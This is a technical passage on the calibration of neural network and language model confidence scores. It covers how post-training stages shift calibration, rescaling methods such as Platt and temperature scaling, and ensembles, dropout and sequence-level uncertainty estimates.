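To see which kind of post-training is responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with cross-entropy on example conversations. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the other two were better. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only after training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy.

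DPO minimises a different loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the model before DPO, and β a constant. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong*, this depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other, not on whether either of them matches a frequency. It has the form of logistic regression, with the same weakness on separable data. If the preferences in the training data are consistent, a larger gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap is large enough.

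In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 22,267 factual questions at successive stages of post-training. They counted the answers with a length-normalised probability of at least 0.95. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 5 percent of these answers would be wrong.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
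|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the trend. The number of confident answers, both right and wrong, rose at each stage, but the number of wrong ones grew faster. Supervised fine-tuning also did some harm here, although it uses cross-entropy. This may be because its example conversations are a much narrower sample than the text a base model learns from. The trend is more reliable than the exact figures, since the paper's tables give 23, 38 or 63 confident errors for the same base model.

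In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO could widen the gap between the two responses when the model was uncertain. This cut confident errors by up to 35 percent compared with ordinary DPO, which suggests that letting the gap grow without limit causes some of these errors.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The chat template also affects the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each instruction-tuned model an MMLU question with one of the four options as the answer. In one condition, the template marked the answer as the assistant's own earlier response, and in the other as part of the user's message. They then asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true".

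On average, the models gave the same answers 15.8 percentage points more confidence when the answers were presented as their own, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.098 higher. The difference in confidence grew to 18 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, and to 27 points when they used words such as "high". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, giving "true" a probability 7.6 points higher. The tendency also appeared on maths problems and on factual questions without listed options.

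The probabilities were also inconsistent. Since exactly one option is correct, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 percent. The average total ranged from about 198 to 315 percent for answers marked as the model's own, and from 135 to 243 percent for answers marked as the user's, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since otherwise it would have given another. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in this experiment the researchers supplied each of the four options in turn.

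Copying the model's answer into a user message before asking about it requires no training and, by the "true" measure, closes about half of the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between the instruction-tuned models and their base versions.

### Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns the same as an error.

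Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and the model can't tell these cases apart. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This is highest at q = 1, while the log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model to behave like the coin predictor that always predicts heads. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that putting all the probability on a single correct response maximises the expected reward. Spreading it over several correct responses would earn just as much, but the reward does not encourage the model to keep any probability on alternatives in case it is wrong.

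They also measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. During training, average confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The calibration error, counted only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already very overconfident before reinforcement learning, and became somewhat more so.

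GRPO can also distort probabilities when it normalizes rewards. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examined models trained to output probabilities for random events, where the reward was the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation made the predictions overconfident, and leaving out this step kept them calibrated.

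To see why, suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time and the model's predictions vary slightly around 0.80. Raising a prediction a little increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the event happens, and reduces it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.2 × 5, so the prediction stays where it is. But rewards within a group vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, which leaves the upward and downward effects weighted 0.8 and 0.2, so predictions rise. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, showed that with other rewards or more than two outcomes, this division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

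In other experiments, reinforcement learning did less harm to calibration. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on 10,000 questions with a right-or-wrong reward. They measured confidence by how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. Llama's ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 on new questions of the kind it had trained on, but rose on the three other sets, most of all on a set of search-engine questions, from 0.119 to 0.169. *Beyond Binary Rewards* likewise found that this training substantially worsens calibration on tasks outside the training domain.

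Xie and colleagues compared training methods on identical data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total for all valid labels. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The average results over seven tasks were:

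| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| More reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

This model's ECE was high to begin with, and neither reinforcement learning nor DPO raised it. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements in ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error. Its training data included questions about whether an answer is correct, so the model was trained directly on the task used to measure its confidence.

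They then let the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions the starting model looked up from 25 to 31 percent, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the share ranged from 2 to 84 percent, so a user could choose how often the model searched.

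### Where to look for confidence in a reasoning model

Reasoning changes which confidence score is best calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, a score based on token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. With reasoning, agreement between sampled answers was best in 13 of 16. Reasoning made the token-based score worse in most cases but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16.

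This may not contradict the finding that reasoning spoils the calibration of semantic confidence, because that finding was clearest for base models, which are well calibrated without reasoning. An overconfident post-trained model often repeats the same wrong answer when it responds directly. Separate chains of reasoning may lead it to different answers, bringing agreement down towards its accuracy. Agreement was still far from calibrated in some cases. For Gemma 3 4B on one set of exam questions, the ECE of agreement fell from 0.752 to 0.542.

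Whether a confidence score is useful also depends on when it is measured and how the model was trained. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train versions of one Qwen model on the same maths problems. They scored confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the score before any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.32 for predicting which problems the model would solve, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After the reasoning, the same kind of score was useful. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions gave 62.8 percent accuracy, compared with 57.4 percent for a vote among all of them. In the version trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, the same selection lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 percent.

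## Recalibration: rescaling the output probability

The easiest way to correct misleading output probabilities is to rescale them without changing the model. A developer runs the model on held-out examples, checks which answers are correct, fits a function that turns the model's score into a probability of being correct, and applies that function to every new score. Guo and colleagues point out that the held-out examples can be the validation set that developers already use to choose training settings. The training set is unsuitable because a large network gets nearly all of it right, so a function fitted to it would push confidence even higher.

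### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the model's score as its only feature. If s is the score and z = log(s / (1 − s)) its logit, the calibrated probability is

$$q = \sigma(a z + b)$$

The developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on held-out examples, each labelled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A slope a between 0 and 1 moves extreme scores towards the middle, while the intercept b moves all scores up or down. Suppose a translation system's sequence probabilities are far too low, and the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = 1.5. A translation with a sequence probability of 0.37 then gets a confidence of 0.75.

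Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins by score and gives each bin its observed accuracy. If 200 predictions score between 0.8 and 0.9 and 130 of them are correct, every future score in that range becomes 0.65. Unlike Platt scaling, this method doesn't assume that the correction has a particular shape, but it has to estimate each bin's accuracy from that bin's examples alone. With 100 examples in a bin and a true accuracy of 0.8, the estimate will usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88. An overconfident network also puts most of its predictions in the top bin, which leaves few examples for the others.

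Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins. It finds the values that minimise the squared error on the held-out examples, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower value:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f \text{ non-decreasing}$$

Isotonic regression sorts the examples by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher accuracy. Suppose that five answers, from lowest to highest score, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are in the wrong order, so they merge and share the value 0.5, which gives confidences of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit any rising curve, but with little data it also fits chance patterns, as in this example, where it gives a confidence of 1 based on two answers.

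### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works on all the logits of a classifier at once. It divides them by a single positive number T before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For an image with the logits 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| T | Rescaled logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
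| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 |
| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.54, 0.26, 0.20 |

As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third. The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier gives the same answers. The method also works if a model provides only its probabilities, since raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the powers gives the same result.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They also explain why fitting T is easy. The log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum, where

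$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log q(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H\bigl(q(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The left side is the model's actual loss. The right side is the average entropy of its predictions, which is the loss we would expect if its probabilities were accurate. The two-class network from the discussion of overconfidence, with a margin of 8 and an accuracy of 90 percent, has an actual loss of 0.800 and an entropy of 0.003. A temperature of 3.6 reduces the margin to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90, which makes both sides equal to 0.325.

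The fit fails if the held-out set contains no errors. Lowering T then always lowers the loss, as larger weights do on separable data, so the fit drives T toward 0 and every confidence toward 1. This can easily happen with small sets, since a classifier with 90 percent accuracy has a 12 percent chance of getting all of 20 examples right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that rescaling can't raise confidence, or adding a little regularisation.

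One can also choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out set. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, compared this rule with the usual one on eight image classifiers and found little difference. For one DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the two rules gave temperatures of 1.86 and 1.78 and lowered the ECE from 0.079 to 0.025 and 0.030, respectively. Every fitted temperature was above 1, so all eight networks had been overconfident.

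### Why one number is often enough

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 by comparing it with more flexible methods. One of these was matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. These are some of their results for ECE:

| Network and data | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
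|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.132 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.020 | did not converge |
| Averaging network, news articles | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Tree-structured LSTM, film reviews | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on 10 of their 15 image classifiers and was usually close to the best on the others. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters when there are 100 classes, and fitting them on 5,000 images made calibration much worse. On the film reviews, which have only two classes, matrix scaling did as well as the other methods.

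"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also tested vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor and constant. The fitted factors were almost all the same, so the extra parameters made no difference. We would expect this if the main fault is that training has made all the logits too large, because dividing them all by the same number can correct that.

Flexible methods can also change the classifier's answers. Guo and colleagues extended binning and isotonic regression to many classes by fitting a separate function for each class and then picking the class with the highest result, which tended to reduce accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes an answer. A developer who only needs the probability that the chosen answer is correct can avoid this problem by fitting Platt scaling or isotonic regression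 to the chosen answer's score alone.

### Results for language models

Language models can need strong corrections. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.80. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from school, university and medical exams. Temperature scaling with 1,000 labelled questions from the same collection brought the ECE of all four to between 0.02 and 0.06, including a version of Mistral 7B that had started at 0.335.

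Rescaling also helps with the task that Dong and colleagues studied. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models turn questions into database queries and fitted Platt scaling to the probability of the whole query. About 1,000 labelled examples were enough to improve substantially on the raw probabilities.

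For a single score of this kind, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept b. It therefore leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any score across 0.5. This is a problem when length or wording makes scores too low, or when most answers are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case where a model stated its confidence on medical exam questions as a number. The best temperature was about 47.9, which changes a stated 0.9 to 0.51 and compresses all the values the model used into the range 0.50 to 0.62.

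Developers sometimes apply a temperature to each token instead, but this is not equivalent to rescaling the probabilities of whole answers. Mattei and Loureiro describe a toy model that writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.51 or B with probability 0.49. The second is nearly a coin toss after A but 99 percent certain after B. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 makes each token less certain, yet it lowers the entropy of the whole output from 1.077 to 1.067, because the model writes B more often and B leads to a predictable ending. Fitting one function to the score of the finished answer avoids this problem.

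### Wrong answers keep their rank

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so wrong answers that ranked above correct ones still do, and AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores but can make them equal. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if the lower-scoring bin has the higher accuracy.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this for language models that answer yes or no to questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, but its AUROC hardly moved, and its confidence was still high on the same wrong answers.

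The choice of score therefore matters more than its ECE after rescaling might suggest. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, applied Platt scaling to several scores for database queries. These are their results on BIRD, a benchmark with large and messy databases, using probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Score | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.083 | 0.746 |
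| Arithmetic mean | 0.067 | 0.717 |
| Geometric mean | 0.064 | 0.697 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.073 | 0.667 |
| Asking the model if the query is correct | 0.069 | 0.588 |

All five scores have a similar ECE after rescaling, but they differ widely in how well they separate right queries from wrong ones. The product, which is the plain sequence probability, separates them best. A query has to be right in every part, so the reasons for distrusting this score in translation matter less here.

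Liu and colleagues improved the ranking by adding information. They sampled 20 queries for each question and counted how often each clause of the chosen query appeared among them. In one query with a wrong column name, the faulty clause had a frequency of only 0.15. They then extended Platt scaling to several scores,

$$q = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_m s_m)$$

which improved both calibration and error detection compared with ordinary Platt scaling. They recommend that the number of held-out examples grow at least with the square of the number of scores.

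### When temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for each input, but with more than two classes it can change the order of the inputs. Suppose that on input A, the top class leads one serious rival by 1 logit, and on input B it leads three rivals by 2 logits each. All other classes are far behind. The top probabilities are:

| T | Input A | Input B |
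|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

B ranks above A when T is below 0.91. The lead over the closest rival determines the ranking at low temperatures, but the number of rivals matters more at high temperatures.

With 1,000 classes, this effect can make the top class's probability rank images in the wrong order. Suppose that on one image the top class leads its closest rival by 3 logits and each of the other 998 classes by 6. Each of those 998 classes has a tiny probability, but together they take most of the total, and the top class gets only 0.28. On a second image, the top class leads its rival by just 0.5 and each of the others by 7. Its probability is 0.40, so this near-tie ranks above the clear winner in the first image. A temperature of 0.5 reverses the order, giving the clear winner 0.99 and the near-tie 0.73.

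Cattelan and Silva found that many accurate classifiers have this kind of problem. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to tune each score and 45,000 to evaluate it. One large vision transformer reached a 2 percent error rate when it answered only the 61.9 percent of images on which it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, also highly accurate, never got below 5 percent, however many images it left unanswered. At low coverage, its error rate rose as it answered fewer images.

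Their remedy is to replace the output probability with the highest logit after normalisation:

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

where μ is the mean of the input's logits and p is a number tuned on held-out data. Dividing by the size of the logits removes their overall scale. With p = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 and the logits 8, 2 and 0 both give a score of 0.79, although their softmax probabilities are 0.94 and 0.997. A larger p gives more influence to the largest logits and less to the many small ones.

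They measured ranking by the average error rate over all levels of coverage, scaled so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Temperature chosen by log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Highest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

With normalised logits, EfficientNet-V2-XL could reach an error rate of 2 percent while answering for 55.3 percent of the images. Normalisation slightly worsened the results of VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved considerably. For the other 26, which can be identified from the tuning data, Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the output probability. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to find a good value of p. After this step, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined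 how well it performed when it could withhold answers.

The classifiers with the worst rankings of their own errors tended to be underconfident, while the highly confident ones had better rankings. Cattelan and Silva suspect that training methods that soften the labels are responsible, such as label smoothing and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

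The highest normalised logit isn't a probability, and feeding the normalised logits into a softmax did not reliably improve calibration. But a developer can tune the score for ranking and then fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to convert it into a probability, since neither will reverse the order of two predictions.

### Calibration methods that hide errors

Methods that calibrate a network during training can make its confidence worse at identifying errors. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with several of these methods and measured how well the resulting confidence identified errors. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 but also the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the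 network already gets right, reduced the ECE to 0.016 and barely affected the AUROC. Zhu and colleagues saw similar harm on ImageNet.

Mixup and label smoothing reduce confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones. This moves average confidence closer to accuracy, which lowers the expected calibration error (ECE), but it also makes the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. A user who withholds low-confidence answers then loses more correct ones for each error caught.

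Temperature scaling did much less damage. With a temperature fitted on validation data, error detection was slightly worse than without rescaling. Even when Zhu and colleagues picked the best temperature for the test set itself, error detection barely improved. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes their general conclusion and argues that calibration can help detect errors on some tasks with the right technique. The results for focal loss also show that the harm isn't inevitable. Still, anyone who needs both calibration and error detection is safer training for accuracy and ranking first, then calibrating with an increasing function of the final score.

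### When the data change after fitting

Rescaled scores are calibrated only for inputs like those in the held-out set, and rescaling can't stop a ReLU network from giving probabilities close to 1 for inputs far from its training data.

Jin and colleagues measured how much the choice of held-out data matters. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and another on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. They also retrained each model on Alpaca with an objective that favours less concentrated probabilities. The ECE on multiple-choice questions was:

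| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions | Retrained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

For two of the four models, the temperature fitted on Alpaca was worse than no correction. Retraining transferred better, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. A temperature fitted on 1,000 labelled questions similar to those in the intended use gave the lowest ECE for every model without changing any answers.

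Even a change of database can affect how well rescaling works. Ramachandran and Sarawagi accepted a query only if its rescaled confidence was at least 0.9. On Spider, a benchmark covering many databases, they accepted 57 percent of the correct queries when the labelled examples came from the same database, and 41 percent when they came from others. On BIRD, only 65 percent of the accepted queries were correct with examples from the same database, and 73 percent with examples from others. If the scores had been calibrated, at least 90 percent would have been correct.

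Such changes can degrade rankings less than they degrade calibrated values. Cattelan and Silva tuned their normalised score for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs and then tested it on corrupted ones. At the second of five levels of corruption, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 58.9 percent. The network could return to 80.8 percent by withholding its least confident answers. It then still answered 58.6 percent of the images using the normalised score, compared with 52.3 percent using the output probability. The cut-off needed for this differs from the one for clean images, and finding it requires labelled corrupted images.

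## Ensembles, dropout and repeated sampling

Rescaling can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as disagreement between predictions. If two networks trained on the same data give different answers, at least one is wrong, however high their output probabilities. Developers can look for disagreement by training several networks, randomly switching off parts of one network, or sampling many answers from one language model.

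### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple procedure:

1. Choose a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the log loss.
2. Train several networks, by default five, on the whole training set. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different random order.
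3. Run every network on the new input and average their class probabilities.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made the results worse, and that the networks varied enough when they started with different initial weights and trained on the data in different orders.

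Averaging an ensemble's probabilities lowers confidence where its members disagree. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.15, and the third gives its remaining 0.85 to "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.70, although each network is at least 85 percent confident in its own answer. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it equals that average only if they all share a top class. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a single member, so averaging reduces overconfidence. If the members were already calibrated, averaging would make the ensemble underconfident, so the averaged probabilities are worth recalibrating on held-out data.

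On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2 percent and a log loss of 0.959. An ensemble of five lowered these to 19.1 percent and 0.809. Adding five more networks helped little, lowering them to 18.7 percent and 0.789.

Ensembles also help with the extreme confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, because each member's probability there approaches 0 or 1 but the members may favour different classes. If five members each chose between two classes by an independent coin toss, all five would agree only one time in 16. But real members are not independent. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

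### Dropout at test time

Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by using dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with a different random selection of units set to zero each time. They average the outputs and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Ten passes can be enough for a reasonable estimate of both the average and the spread.

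"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tests repeated sampling with dropout on an image of the digit 1, rotated progressively to make 12 images, with 100 passes for each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the output probability of a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which units dropout had turned off. A class could therefore get a probability near 1 in one pass and near 0 in the next.

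Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout's random selections as samples from an approximate posterior over the network's weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that developers often fix the dropout rate without tuning it to the training data, whereas any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on those data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. In their tests on digits and house numbers, separately trained networks clearly did better than the same number of dropout passes. Dropout is still attractive because it needs only one stored network. Dong and colleagues used the variation between passes as one input to a trained confidence model.

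### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

An average of 0.5 can arise because every member gives 0.5 or because some members give a high probability and others a low one. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the same either way, but it splits into two parts that differ:

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Bigr]}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

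Here $p_m$ is the prediction of member m, M is the number of members, and I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, meaning how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which member produced it. If all members make the same prediction, I is zero. For two members and two classes:

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
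|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If all the ensemble members give 0.50, they may have learned that the two outcomes are equally likely for this input, in which case more training data would not help. If some give 0.95 and others 0.05, they have learned different rules from the same data, and more examples of this kind would probably show which rule is right. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty data (or aleatoric) uncertainty and the second knowledge (or epistemic) uncertainty. Separating the two this way is unreliable when the members are all overconfident, because their average entropy then understates how ambiguous the input is.

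Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor confidence score on its own. If every member gives a fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads, disagreement is zero, but the ensemble will still be wrong half the time. Estimating the chance of an error requires the total uncertainty. Disagreement helps to identify inputs that the training data did not cover well.

### When the data drift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested these methods on data that differ from the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of severity. They also replaced some of the input categories of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements with random ones. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

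| Data | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its single correction, fitted on clean images, became too weak as the distortions grew. An ensemble's correction depends on the input, because the members disagree more on strange images. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on distorted images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of the ten-network ensemble was not simply due to its extra weights. Five members gave most of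 the benefit of a larger ensemble.

The advertising data are an exception. The ensemble had a better Brier score there than a single network but no lower ECE, and temperature scaling did more harm than good. Calibration got worse for every method as drift increased, so an ensemble only delays the problem.

Ovadia and colleagues also tried a faster version of dropout that switches off only inputs to the last layer, so each extra pass repeats just that layer. On CIFAR-10 its median ECE was 0.136, slightly worse than an ordinary network's. Gal and Ghahramani's digit experiment used dropout in this position, so its plots are weak evidence that the faster version works under drift.

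### Ensembles that write sequences

For a classifier with ten classes, the entropy is a sum of ten terms. A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can write more than 10⁸⁹ different 20-token outputs, and the exact entropy is a sum over all of them. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes the possible outputs as a tree with a branch for every token at every step, and the entropy of the full output depends on the whole tree.

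Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore estimate it from a few outputs. One estimate averages the negative log probabilities of S sampled outputs, each divided by its length:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\ln P(y_s \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the ensemble's averaged probability and $L_s$ the length of output $y_s$. The alternative is to average the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position of those outputs. This is more stable with few samples because it uses the whole vocabulary at each step, but it depends less on the tokens actually written. In practice they take the outputs from beam search, which finds each one only once, and weight them by their probability.

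Disagreement is harder to estimate. Mutual information requires samples from each member separately, while a working system only produces outputs from the combined ensemble. Malinin and Gales introduced a related measure, reverse mutual information, which needs only the combined outputs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{p_m(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Reverse mutual information is large when the ensemble's average prediction assigns substantial probability to outputs to which some members assign very little. For two members that assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to the same one of two possible outputs, it equals 0.83 nats.

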